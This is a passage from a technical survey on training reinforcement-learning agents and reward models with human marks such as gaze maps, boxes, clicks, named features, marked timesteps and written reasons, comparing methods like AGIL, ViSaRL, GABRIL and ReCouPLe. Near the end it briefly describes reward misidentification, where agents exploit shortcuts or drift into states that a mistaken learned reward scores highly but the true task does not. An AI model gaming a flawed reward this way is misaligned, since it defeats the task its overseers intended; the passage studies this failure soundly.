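EXPAND, Attention-Align and Concept-PPO use a person's marks only during training, so the finished agent acts on ordinary images. Another approach gives the agent the marks as input at every step. People mark a few frames, and a second network, the saliency predictor, learns to mark the rest, as Concept-PPO's attention guider does. The program can multiply the image by the predicted map, which darkens everything outside the marks, or add the map to the image as an extra channel beside the colours. It can also use the maps to pretrain the network that turns images into features. The agent's attention doesn't have to match the marks, but the agent depends on the predictor for as long as it runs.

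### A mask learned from gaze

*AGIL* (Attention Guided Imitation Learning; Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) got its marks from eye tracking. It recorded three amateurs playing eight Atari games for about 22 hours in total and trained two networks on the recordings. The gaze network takes the last four frames and the motion between frames, and outputs a map of where the player is probably looking. The policy network then predicts the player's key press. It has two branches, one for the original frame and one for the frame multiplied pixel by pixel by the predicted map, and it averages their results.

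The gaze network scored above 0.93 in every game on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A classic model that picks out visually striking areas scored between 0.35 and 0.69, so the players were evidently looking at what the task required rather than at whatever stood out. Fifteen minutes of recordings were enough for a score above 0.94 in seven of the games. The average correlation between predicted and actual gaze fell from 0.48 for the player the network had learned from to 0.39 for other players.

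With the predicted map, the policy network got 61.6% of the key presses in Seaquest right, up from 46.0%, and its average game score rose from 252 to 789. In Breakout the score rose from 1.6 to 19.9. The extra branch may account for part of these gains. But a two-branch network that Zhang and colleagues tested with a second input sharp only around the player's recorded gaze got 51.4% right in Seaquest. They suggest that a predicted map can cover several objects that the player is keeping track of, while a recorded gaze position is a single, noisy point.

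They also give an example of two identical enemies, one to the left of the submarine and one above it. The player's gaze shows which enemy the next move is aimed at, which helps a network that has to copy the player's decision. EXPAND's boxes would cover both enemies if both mattered, so a reinforcement learning agent would still have to work out which one to attack.

### Ex-AGIL and frames that nobody marked

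Guan and colleagues adapted AGIL to reinforcement learning to compare it with EXPAND. In their version, Ex-AGIL, the first network predicts the trainer's boxes instead of gaze. The second is a deep Q-network that learns from rewards and judgements as DQN-Feedback does, but its input is masked images. Ex-AGIL updates both networks at every training step, whereas Zhang and colleagues finished training AGIL's gaze network before starting on the policy.

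Ex-AGIL did better than DQN-Feedback only in Pong and did worse in the visually richer tasks. Guan and colleagues point out that the predictor may fail on states it hasn't seen and that the boxes don't directly regularise the policy.

The basket game illustrates how such a failure affects the policy. Suppose the apple has a brightness of 0.8. In frames like those the trainer marked, the predictor gives the apple a value of 0.9, so the policy receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Later the agent plays well enough to reach a level with a new background, where the predictor gives the apple only 0.1. The policy now receives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which makes the apple almost invisible. Even an agent with perfect judgement about where to move the basket would miss it. The error also harms further learning, because the Q-network associates the lost points with a scene that seems to contain no apple, and lowers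 its values for scenes that really contain none.

An improving agent keeps reaching new states, so these errors are hard to avoid in reinforcement learning. AGIL's agent also met new frames when it played by itself, but it could still use its unmasked branch to find an object that the mask had hidden. Guan and colleagues describe the input to Ex-AGIL's policy only as the masked image. If Ex-AGIL had no unmasked branch, it lacked this protection.

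Training both networks at once probably added to the problem. The first masks are arbitrary because the trainer hasn't marked anything yet, and every later change in the predictor changes the Q-network's input for the stored frames. This does less harm in Pong, where the predictor only has to find the same three objects every time, than in Pixel-Taxi, where a mistake can hide the passenger the taxi should collect. EXPAND avoids this problem because it applies the boxes only to frames that the trainer's feedback covers and needs no mask when the agent plays.

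### ViSaRL's pipeline

AGIL also learns its visual features from scratch. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) notes that, without a pretrained feature extractor, AGIL would need far more data for robot vision. ViSaRL, the robot method that Liang and colleagues built around their click tool, uses the marks to help pretrain its features. Its human marks come without evaluative feedback, so the policy in simulation learns only from the environment's reward.

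1. Any policy, even a random one, collects a set of images.
2. An annotator clicks on the relevant points in a few randomly chosen frames.
3. A saliency predictor called PiCANet learns to produce the same kind of map for any image. For each pixel, it learns which other parts of the image provide useful context, both nearby and across the whole scene.
4. PiCANet marks the rest of the images.
5. A transformer called MultiMAE learns from the pairs of images and maps. The program hides three quarters of the patches, and the transformer has to fill them in.
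6. The program freezes the transformer and trains a policy on its output with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm suited to continuous movements. PiCANet marks each new camera image before the transformer processes it.

The marks shape the features in the fifth step. If the hidden patches include the bright spot on a drawer handle, the transformer can restore the spot by recognising the handle in the visible part of the image. Its features therefore come to represent where the relevant objects are.

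Liang and colleagues had annotators mark ten frames per task for the real robot. They give no other fixed number, but they tested predictors trained on 5, 10, 20 and 30 frames. The average error per pixel fell from 0.0086 with 5 frames to 0.0020 with 30. Both errors are small partly because the maps are nearly empty. If the annotator clicks twice, a blank prediction has an error of only about 0.019. Training on 5 frames removes a little over half of that error, and training on 30 removes about nine tenths. A second measure, the overlap between predicted and actual marks, hardly changed. Liang and colleagues didn't test how the number of marked frames affects the robot's success.

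Without any clicks on robot scenes, a PiCANet trained on a standard collection of 10,553 images picked out the robot arm but missed the drawer handle. The arm is the most prominent thing in the picture, but the task depends on the handle. (*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) gets its maps from a vision-language model instead of a person.)

Running the predictor at every step also takes time. Liang and colleagues removed two of PiCANet's layers, which cut the time per frame from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds. Over the million steps of a training run, that saves about 25 hours.

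### Success rates in simulation

Meta-World is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liang and colleagues used four of them: reaching a target and opening a drawer, a faucet and a door. They also tested a simpler version of the method, in which a convolutional network learns along with the policy, without pretraining.

| Encoder | Input | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Saliency map alone | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
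| Convolutional | Image masked by the map | 0.36 ± 0.08 |
| Convolutional | Plain image | 0.46 ± 0.11 |
| Convolutional | Image with the map as an extra channel | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| Transformer | Image, no saliency at any stage | 0.48 ± 0.12 |
| Transformer | Image, with saliency in pretraining only | 0.57 ± 0.10 |
| Transformer | Image and saliency throughout | 0.65 ± 0.07 |

These averages come from only three training runs per method, and the errors are wide. More than half of the extra channel's gain over the plain image comes from the drawer-opening task, where the plain-image agent succeeded 18% of the time, plus or minus 25 points. In the faucet task, the extra channel added just 4 points. The four task results in the last row average 0.71, but the published average is 0.65.

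The transformer's largest gain was in the faucet task, from 0.18 to 0.62, but the convolutional network reached 0.82 there with the plain image. Saliency seems to have partly made up for a weakness in the transformer's frozen features, which the convolutional network avoided by learning its features during the task.

The agent that uses only pretraining receives no predicted map while it learns the task or acts, so the predictor's errors can't mislead it then. It still gained 9 points over the agent without saliency, about half of what the full method gained. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to new observations during training that the pretraining images didn't cover.

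They also tested whether any extra picture of the scene would have helped as much as the human marks. They gave the transformer either a depth map, which records how far away each point is, or surface normals, which record the direction each surface faces. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rate was 0.47 with the image alone, 0.42 with depth added and 0.46 with surface normals added. Adding saliency raised all three rates, to between 0.66 and 0.71. Depth and surface normals describe the whole scene without singling out the handle, so this is fairly good evidence that the transformer benefited from knowing what was relevant, not just from having a second input.

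The transformer version beat the next best method by only 4% on average on the DeepMind Control tasks, which involve simple simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker. But its lead was much larger in tests with changed backgrounds.

### Why masking lost to an extra channel

Liang and colleagues suspect that the encoder had trouble distinguishing similarly masked images. The arithmetic supports this, because masking multiplies each pixel's brightness by its saliency, and different pairs can give the same product. A dark gripper pixel with a brightness of 0.1 and a saliency of 0.9 becomes 0.09, and so does a bright wall pixel with a brightness of 0.9 and a saliency of 0.1, so the policy can't distinguish them.

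An extra channel keeps the two numbers separate. If the predictor gives the apple in the basket game 0.1 by mistake, a masked policy receives 0.08, while a policy with an extra channel receives both 0.8 and 0.1 and can learn to trust the image. It can also learn to mask if masking helps. For a pixel with brightness $x$ and saliency $m$, a single standard unit of a neural network can compute

$$\max(0,\; x + m - 1),$$

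which equals $x$ when $m$ is 1 and 0 when $m$ is 0. So the extra channel lets the network reproduce a hard mask where one is useful, without forcing a mask on it everywhere.

The map alone discards even more information, which fits its success rate of 0.05. A round spot on the gripper shows its position but not its orientation, which the robot needs to know to grasp a handle. Masking also removes the surroundings of the marked objects, such as the table edge that helps the robot judge position.

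Yuan and colleagues chose an extra channel for the visual feedback on their platform, but later results are less favourable to it. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using gaze to train imitation-learning agents in 15 Atari games. Compared with ordinary imitation, an extra gaze channel lowered scores by 11.8% on average, while AGIL raised them by 3.5%. When the researchers added a shortcut by showing the player's previous action in the image, the extra channel lowered scores by 1.4% and AGIL raised them by 8.0%. Erdem Bıyık is an author of both *GABRIL* and the ViSaRL paper, so bias against the older method is unlikely to explain these results.

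AGIL's success is compatible with the Meta-World result, because AGIL keeps the original frame beside the masked one. The extra channel's failure is harder to explain, because the channel doesn't hide anything either. The difference may lie in the marks. A player's gaze is closely tied to the next move, so a network can learn to rely on it too heavily and then act badly when the gaze map is wrong. A click on a drawer handle gives no such hint about the next movement. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested the channel without the pretraining that produced ViSaRL's best results.

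GABRIL uses gaze only in an alignment loss, so it needs no gaze map during play. It raised scores by 13.0% in the ordinary games and 27.1% in the games with a shortcut. Alignment losses may be easier to use in imitation, where the correct actions stay fixed, than in Q-learning, where the targets keep changing.

### Real robots and predicted gaze

Liang and colleagues also tested ViSaRL on a real robot arm, in ten trials of each of four tabletop tasks. The robot succeeded in 27 of 40 trials with saliency, and in 14 of 40 with the same kind of transformer without it. The gap was smallest for picking up an apple (8 successes against 6) and largest for putting an apple in a bowl (6 against 1). If the trials were independent, chance would produce an overall gap this large less than 1% of the time.

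Those policies learned by imitating ten demonstrations per task, not by reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that saliency improves the features a robot uses, but it can't show that a robot would need less trial and error to learn.

The most recent version of the pipeline also relies on imitation. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of people controlling a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. They drew a crosshair at the gaze position on each camera image and fine-tuned a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements, to copy the demonstrations. When the robot acts by itself, a small model predicts where to draw the crosshair. Average success over six tasks rose from 26.3% to 56.0%. Using the same gaze data only in a training loss gave 33.3%.

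In the task of catching a rolling ball, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate policy for each kind of crosshair and ran 50 trials with each.

| Crosshair | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% |
| Ball's estimated position about half a second later | 38% |
| Ball's current position | 12% |
| Random position | 10% |
| None | 14% |

The third crosshair was on the ball in 94.5% of the frames the researchers checked, yet it helped no more than a random one. Presumably the robot could already find the ball but lacked information about where it was going. A click or box that marks an object's present position might likewise add little if the agent can already locate the object and has learned that it matters. Human gaze helped more than the calculated future position, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

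Removing the crosshair when the robot acted lowered success in a bowl-stacking task from 72% to 58%, still well above the 38% of a policy trained without gaze. The robot can thus partly manage without the crosshair, but a misplaced one could be more harmful. Zhou and colleagues list dependence on the gaze predictor as a limitation. The predictor's average error is about 10 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, but they haven't studied errors it makes with high confidence. The random-crosshair experiment doesn't test the effect of such errors, because that policy was trained with random crosshairs and could learn to ignore them. A stricter test would take the policy trained with human gaze and put its crosshair on the wrong bowl.

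## Marking the features or moments behind a preference

Marks can also train a reward model, which the agent needs only while it is learning. A person chooses between two clips of behaviour and marks what decided the choice, such as a feature like speed or the moment a robot fell over. The reward model learns from both the choice and the marks. Marks could help a great deal because a preference between clips is even more ambiguous than a judgement of a single action. Mistakes also have wider effects, since any shortcut the reward model learns affects every agent trained with it.

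### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added one question to the usual comparison. After choosing between two simulated drives, the user also names the feature most responsible for the choice. The reward is linear, a weighted sum of seven features that include speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The program estimates the user's weights by keeping a probability for each candidate set.

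The choice between the drives updates these probabilities through the Bradley-Terry model. For the second answer, Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. If $\theta_f$ is the weight of feature $f$ and $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two drives on that feature, the probability that the user names $f$ is

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i |\Delta_i|}},$$

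where a higher $\beta$ means more reliable answers.

Suppose drive A is one unit faster than drive B and also keeps one unit more distance from other cars. A hurried user gives speed a weight of 3 and distance a weight of 1, and a cautious user does the reverse. With $\beta$ at 1, both users prefer A 98% of the time, so the program can't tell from the choice which user is answering. But the cautious user names distance 88% of the time, and the hurried user only 12%. If the program initially considered both users equally likely, the answer "distance" raises the probability that the user is cautious from 50% to 88%.

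As printed, the formula only suits features that the user likes. It implies that people would be least likely to name a feature with a large negative weight, even if that feature put them off. When Basu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from real answers, they take the absolute value of the whole product, which avoids the problem.

In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 queries, the extra question led to more accurate weights than comparisons alone. The advantage held when the simulated users made mistakes, but disappeared as their feature answers became random. Letting users answer "I don't know" when several features contributed about equally also helped. In one test case, it raised the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. But the probability fell to 0.23 when the program also allowed for such answers in choosing its questions.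 Basu and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they suspect that their way of selecting questions works badly with this model of the user.

Ten students then tested the method, each answering 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it. In ten new traffic situations, they chose between the drives that the two learned rewards produced, and 74% of the time they picked the drive from the reward learned with the feature question. Answering the extra question presumably took more effort, so this was not a comparison at equal effort.

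Some of the gain may also have come from people choosing between drives more accurately. In a pilot study, the estimated $\beta$ for this choice was 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, these values correspond to choosing correctly 94% and 69% of the time. Basu and colleagues suggest that their program favours pairs that differ in only a few features because the feature answer is then more useful, and that such pairs are also easier to compare.

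### Judging the reward model's own explanation

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) reverse the roles, so that the program computes how much each feature influences the reward model and a person judges whether these influences make sense.

In one example, a car learns from ranked drives in which the driver always stops for pedestrians with dogs. The reward model might have learned any of four rules that fit these data: stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including leaves. The tester picks a situation from the data and asks for an explanation of its reward. If the feature "dogs" has little influence on the reward, the tester can predict that the car may not stop for a dog on its own, even though the data include no such case. The tester then rejects the explanation and either chooses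 the better of two explanations from different candidate rewards or supplies the correct influences directly.

For a linear reward, the program discards every candidate that conflicts with the tester's answers. For a neural network, it adds a loss that pulls the model's explanation towards the one the tester preferred. This loss resembles an attention alignment loss, but it trains the reward model instead of the agent.

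In theory, a linear reward can be learned from very little of this feedback. Its gradient is its list of weights, which is the same in every state, so one correct explanation gives the whole reward. Each ranking of two explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven rankings would rule out 99% of them. But the proof assumes that the explanations are random vectors, and real ones may not be. In the experiments, accuracy stopped improving at 64 rankings for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

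Mahmud and colleagues tested two versions of the gradient. One keeps the sign, which shows whether a feature raises or lowers the reward. The other takes the absolute value, as model saliency maps usually do. This removes the sign, so five features have 32 possible combinations of signs. The table gives the average reward that agents earned in new test situations, over 60 runs with different random seeds.

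| Task | No explanations | Ranked gradients with signs | Ranked gradients without signs | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for pedestrians and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose safe, comfortable routes | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins and avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

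Explanations without signs were enough in the water task, where the agent only had to learn that the penalty came from the water and not from its position on the grid. But in the dog task they led to much worse results than no explanations at all. A reward model can satisfy such an explanation by giving dogs a large weight with the wrong sign. Mahmud and colleagues conclude from their tests of ranking accuracy that any of their explanation types improves on the standard methods, but the dog task scores contradict this.

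Boxes also don't show whether a feature is good or bad. Preferences can, but only if the feature varies in the clips people compare. In the lava task, no training example contained lava, so the rankings of trajectories couldn't show whether it was good or bad.

Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. A human tester would have to judge lists of positive and negative numbers, whereas Basu and colleagues' users only had to name one feature.

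### Swapping the features nobody mentioned

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to compare individual features as well as whole examples. Someone choosing between two mushrooms might prefer mushroom A overall and like its colour better, but prefer the smell of mushroom B. The overall choice alone would push the reward model to favour both A's colour and A's smell, and the answer about smell corrects this.

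The reward is again a weighted sum of features. The loss combines an ordinary preference loss on whole examples with the same kind of loss on each feature:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{examples}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the loss that comes from features, not the reliability of the answers. Peng and colleagues found that 0.5 consistently worked best.

Second, the person describes which features mattered to the choice, and the program assumes that any feature they don't mention was irrelevant. It can then swap that feature's values between the two examples and keep the person's choice as the label. (EXPAND blurs the unmarked parts of an image based on the same assumption.) In Peng and colleagues' example, each mushroom has two features. The person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first feature, which might be the amount of poison. Swapping the second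 feature produces a new training pair, in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

The swap matters because the original pair allows the wrong explanation. Let the weights be $w_1$ and $w_2$. The original choice only requires

$$10w_1 + w_2 < 0,$$

and weights of 0 and −1 satisfy it. These weights would explain the choice by the second feature alone. The new pair requires

$$10w_1 - w_2 < 0,$$

which rules them out, because (0, 2) would have a reward of −2 and (10, 1) a reward of −1. To satisfy both conditions, $w_1$ must be negative and $w_2$ must be less than ten times as large, in either direction.

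The conditions alone would allow the second feature a considerable weight, but minimising the training loss moves that weight towards zero. Suppose $w_1$ is −0.2. On the original pair alone, the loss is 0.05 when $w_2$ is −1 and 0.13 when $w_2$ is 0, so training would favour using the irrelevant feature. With the swapped pair included, the total loss is 0.36 when $w_2$ is −1 and 0.25 when $w_2$ is 0, so training favours ignoring that feature.

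If a person leaves $k$ features unmentioned, the program can swap any combination of them, which gives up to

$$2^k - 1$$

new pairs. One unmentioned feature gives one new pair, three give seven and five give 31. The number is lower when the two examples already share some values, since swapping equal values changes nothing. The new pairs are also not independent evidence. They all rest on one choice and one description, so a single forgotten feature can put wrong labels on many of them.

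Peng and colleagues apply the rule cautiously, assuming that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant only for the values in the pair being compared. If they assumed the feature never mattered, the program could fill in any value. With three possible values per feature and five unmentioned features, one comparison could then produce 59,049 labelled pairs, compared with at most 32, including the original, under their assumption.

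### Mushrooms, flights and user effort

In the first experiment, a simulated trainer with perfect knowledge judged mushrooms with six features, such as colour, shape and smell. Peng and colleagues created six reward functions, two each in which all six features, three features or only one feature mattered. They measured how much probability the learned model assigned to the best mushroom. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than learning from ordinary preferences did, and it did slightly better than versions that used only the feature comparisons or only the swaps. Its lead was largest when few features mattered. This fits the number of possible swaps, which is up to 31 when a description mentions one feature and zero when it mentions all six.

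The second experiment used flights with eight features, such as the price, the number of stops and the airline. Real people wrote the descriptions, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", to convey a given reward function. GPT-4, a language model, turned each description into a list of relevant features. The full method again learned faster than the method using ordinary preferences, averaged over 20 reward functions with five runs each. Peng and colleagues publish both results as learning curves without exact scores, so it is hard to say how many comparisons the full method would save.

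A user study had 36 participants in three groups of 12. The first group compared mushrooms, the second also compared the mushrooms' features, and the third did both and described the important features. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of the six reward functions. Models trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate, particularly when few features mattered.

However, the participants received the reward functions and learned to calculate each mushroom's score from them, so they could see which features counted and weren't expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report the relevant features when they know them, which is easier than working out why they prefer one drive or one robot movement to another.

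The results on effort are difficult to interpret. Compared with the group that only compared mushrooms, the group that also compared features found describing their preferences harder (p = 0.02) and took longer (p = 0.03). The third group didn't differ significantly from the first on either measure (p = 0.43 and 0.41), although its members did everything the second group did and also wrote descriptions. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features is a more natural way to give feedback, but this doesn't explain why adding descriptions would make the feature comparisons less work. Each group had 12 different people, so chance differences between the groups are at least as plausible an explanation, and the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort.

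### Marking the moments that decided a choice

A robot's state may combine readings from many sensors, which most people can't interpret one by one. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) therefore has people mark timesteps instead of features. After comparing two clips, the person marks the steps in each that mattered for the choice. Each clip gets a list with a 1 for every marked step and a 0 for every other step.

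The reward model is a neural network that assigns a reward to each step, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. To find out which steps it is sensitive to, the program uses SmoothGrad, a way of computing a model saliency map that is less affected by noise than a single gradient. It slightly alters the input 16 times at random and averages the gradients. If $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the state and action at step $t$, the attribution for that step is

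$$\xi_t = \sum_d \left| \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} \frac{\partial \hat{r}(x_t + \epsilon_i)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \right|,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the $i$-th random change and $d$ runs over the numbers in $x_t$. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{marks}} + 0.23\,L_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The second part penalises differences between the attributions and the person's marks. The third adds up all the attributions to encourage the model to rely on few steps, because people's explanations usually mention only a few things.

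To compare an attribution with a mark, the program converts the attribution into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-\xi_t})$. An attribution of 3 becomes 0.95, which fits a marked step well. But attributions can't be negative, so the probability never falls below 0.5, even for a step with no influence. The loss can still push unmarked steps towards zero influence, but their probabilities will always fit poorly.

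A high attribution also doesn't show whether the reward is high or low. If someone marks the moment when a robot falls, the marks make the model sensitive to the robot's state at that moment, but the model has to learn from the preference that falling is bad. Since the model scores every step separately, it also has trouble matching marks that distinguish between nearly identical moments. It can't be very sensitive at the last marked step and insensitive at the next one if the robot has hardly moved.

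Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots, Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper, against PEBBLE, an existing preference-based method. The agents trained for two million steps, with 700 comparisons and ten runs for each condition. With perfect preferences, the average score during training was higher with marks for all three robots. The improvement was clear only for Hopper, because the confidence intervals overlapped for Walker and HalfCheetah. Both methods eventually reached the same reward, so the marks affected only the speed of learning.

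Further tests used five kinds of simulated faulty teacher from the B-Pref benchmark. They choose somewhat randomly, sometimes give the wrong answer, skip pairs in which neither clip is good, call similar clips equal, or pay more attention to the end of a clip. Learning was significantly faster with marks in several tests, and Karalus reports no case in which marks reduced performance. The faults affect only the choice between clips, so the tests show that marks can help when preferences are unreliable but don't show whether the method tolerates unreliable marks.

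The simulated trainer, not a person, made all the marks by applying Integrated Gradients, another gradient-based attribution method, to an agent that had already learned the task. The marks therefore show when the inputs strongly affected that agent's actions, which may not be when a person would see the decisive difference between two clips. The sparsity penalty needs no marks, so it could have produced some of the improvement over PEBBLE by itself.

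### Reasons as tags

Four papers from 2026 add reasons to preferences in other forms. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* used real annotations for 350 comparisons of a robot driving around obstacles. Its reward model has two outputs that share an internal layer. One predicts the reward, and the other predicts which reason tags the person selected, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Learning to predict the tags is meant to improve the shared layer, which the reward also depends on.

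The paper compares this with a simple regularisation method that needs no extra human input and penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. The agent trained on the environment's reward plus the learned reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators also compared the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal (weight 0.1) | Reached the goal (weight 0.2) | Annotators' rating (weight 0.1) | Annotators' rating (weight 0.2) |
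|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons clearly helped a model that had no regularisation. But regularisation alone did better than reasons alone in all four columns, and adding reasons to regularisation improved the result in only one. With so few comparisons, the reward model may have been overfitting, in which case almost any sensible constraint would help.

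The model can also learn to predict the reasons without using them to compute the reward. The shared layer can contain both the distance to obstacles and some shortcut, so the reward output can rely on the shortcut while the other output correctly predicts "safe clearance". Karalus's loss constrains the reward more directly, because it penalises the reward model's own sensitivity.

### Reasons as sentences

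*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward more closely to the reason. In its method, ReCouPLe, a language model turns a written reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers that represents a direction in a mathematical space. A trainable network places each clip in the same space. ReCouPLe splits the clip's reward into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder, then trains the reward model so that the first part explains the person's choice.

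Suppose a large red cube gets 2.5 more points of reward than a small blue one. One point comes from the part of the reward that matches the stated reason, "larger", and 1.5 come from the rest, which includes colour. Ordinary preference training would change this reward little, because a lead of 2.5 already predicts the choice with 92% probability. ReCouPLe counts only the one point, which gives 73%, so training has to increase the influence of size. The stricter of its two versions also penalises the remaining 1.5-point difference until the cubes' rewards differ only because of size.

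Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. They reversed the colours in the test. For a picking task with camera images, a reward model trained on preferences alone from two tasks chose correctly in only 17% of the test pairs, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, evidently because it had learned the colour. With four training tasks, it reached 53%. The strict version of ReCouPLe reached 71% with two tasks and 96% with four.

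One baseline adapted Peng and colleagues' method and reached 29% with two tasks and 81% with four. But it kept only the feature comparison and left out the swaps. Swapping the cubes' colours while keeping the label would have been the most direct remedy for this shortcut, so the result is weak evidence about the swap rule. The rule would have been hard to apply, though, because the program would have needed a way to edit the colours in a clip.

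In a version of the picking task where the model receives the state directly instead of images, accuracy after the colour change was 54% without reasons, 82% with a reason for every comparison and 78% with reasons for only a quarter of them. This suggests that people may not need to explain most of their choices. However, the program generated the reasons, and in this task every reason was correct and named the same feature. A real person's explanations would vary more, so explaining only a quarter of the comparisons might help less.

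*PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects similar annotations for language-model agents. People compare two responses, label whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant, and explain their choice in writing. The annotations can guide a language model that judges new responses to the same request, or train a reward model that then judges responses without them. In either case, a language model can interpret the explanations without a fixed list of features.

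A robot can also point out features to the person. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot names the features it is uncertain about and asks the user to focus on them when comparing two trajectories. The learning rule then assumes that the other features had no influence on the answer, so the method relies on the user's cooperation. If the robot asks about speed but the user chooses a drive because it keeps more distance, the program will attribute the choice to speed.

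### What the methods assume about the reward

A method that makes stronger assumptions about the reward can learn more from each mark, but it fails when those assumptions are wrong.

| Method | Form of the reward | Assumption about the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Weighted sum of named features | People tend to name the feature that contributed most |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Weighted sum or neural network | The right reward has influences like those the tester prefers |
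| Peng and colleagues | Weighted sum of named features | Unmentioned features were irrelevant to this choice |
| Karalus | Neural network that scores each step | The reward is sensitive at marked steps and flat elsewhere |
| *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling* | Neural network on chosen features | Whatever predicts the reasons also helps predict the reward |
| Hwang and colleagues | Match between a clip and the task description | The stated reason accounts for the choice |

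A weighted sum can't represent a feature that is good in one situation and bad in another. Suppose a passenger likes speed on an empty road and dislikes it near pedestrians. No single weight for speed fits both cases, and more marks won't change that. Adding "speed near pedestrians" as a separate feature would help, but someone would have to think of it in advance. A neural network can learn the distinction without being given that feature, but then an explanation from the empty road reveals little about the crowded one, so the tester has to check both.

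Named features also limit what people can express. Basu and colleagues' list has no feature for hard braking, so a passenger who dislikes it would have to name something else, perhaps speed, or answer "I don't know". With timesteps, the passenger could mark the moment the car braked. The reward model would still have to learn from other comparisons whether the braking, the speed or the car in front was the reason.

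## Whether the trained agent decides for the right reasons

A reward model or an agent can match every human judgement and still rely on the wrong feature. Marks should make this less likely, but a high score doesn't show that they did, because an agent that relies on a shortcut also scores well while the shortcut works. To find out what an agent relies on, researchers have to change the scene and see whether its behaviour changes.

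### How a correct label teaches a shortcut

When a model learns to depend on a shortcut, researchers call it causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens in a reward model. The paper also describes a similar mistake by agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get a coin. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

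A reward model can learn the same mistake from preferences that are all correct. Suppose the model adds up two features: whether the agent got the coin (1 or 0) and how far right it went (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end). In every training pair, one agent runs to the end and gets the coin, while the other stays at the start. The person always prefers the first. In the test, the coin is in the middle. One agent takes it and stops, and the other jumps over it and runs to the end. The table gives the reward model's probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that the agent with the coin is preferred.

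| Weight of the coin | Weight of the distance | Training pairs | Coin in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 68% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 18% |

All three reward models fit the training preferences equally well, so more comparisons of the same kind can't separate them. If a person also marks the coin, the program can swap the unmarked distances between the two training clips, as in Peng and colleagues' method. The three models then give the new pair probabilities of 95%, 50% and 5%, so training on it favours the first model.

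*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem systematically and found that irrelevant features, errors in the preferences and missing information about the state can all make it worse. Human marks on the image address the irrelevant features most directly. They can't make up for missing information, because people can only mark what the image shows.

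Tien and colleagues also found that an agent trained on a mistaken reward tends to move into situations unlike those the reward model learned from, where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low. A rising learned reward is therefore not evidence that the agent is doing the task, and its performance has to be measured with the true reward.

### Three claims and their tests

Researchers who train agents with human marks may claim that the agent scores higher, that its saliency map resembles the marks, or that its choices causally depend on the marked features. Any one of these claims can be true without the others being true.

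To test whether human marks improve an agent's scores, researchers need to compare agents that differ only in whether they received marks. But a driving agent that brakes for billboards instead of stop signs will still score well if every stop sign in the test has a billboard beside it.

Testing whether the agent's saliency maps resemble human marks requires new images, human marks for them, and a measure of how well the two match. Concept-PPO's user study tested something close to this by comparing the objects people considered important with those the agent seemed to focus on. However, a map can highlight a stop sign even when the agent's action depends on a billboard. This can happen, for instance, if the map comes from an attention layer whose output the later layers hardly use.

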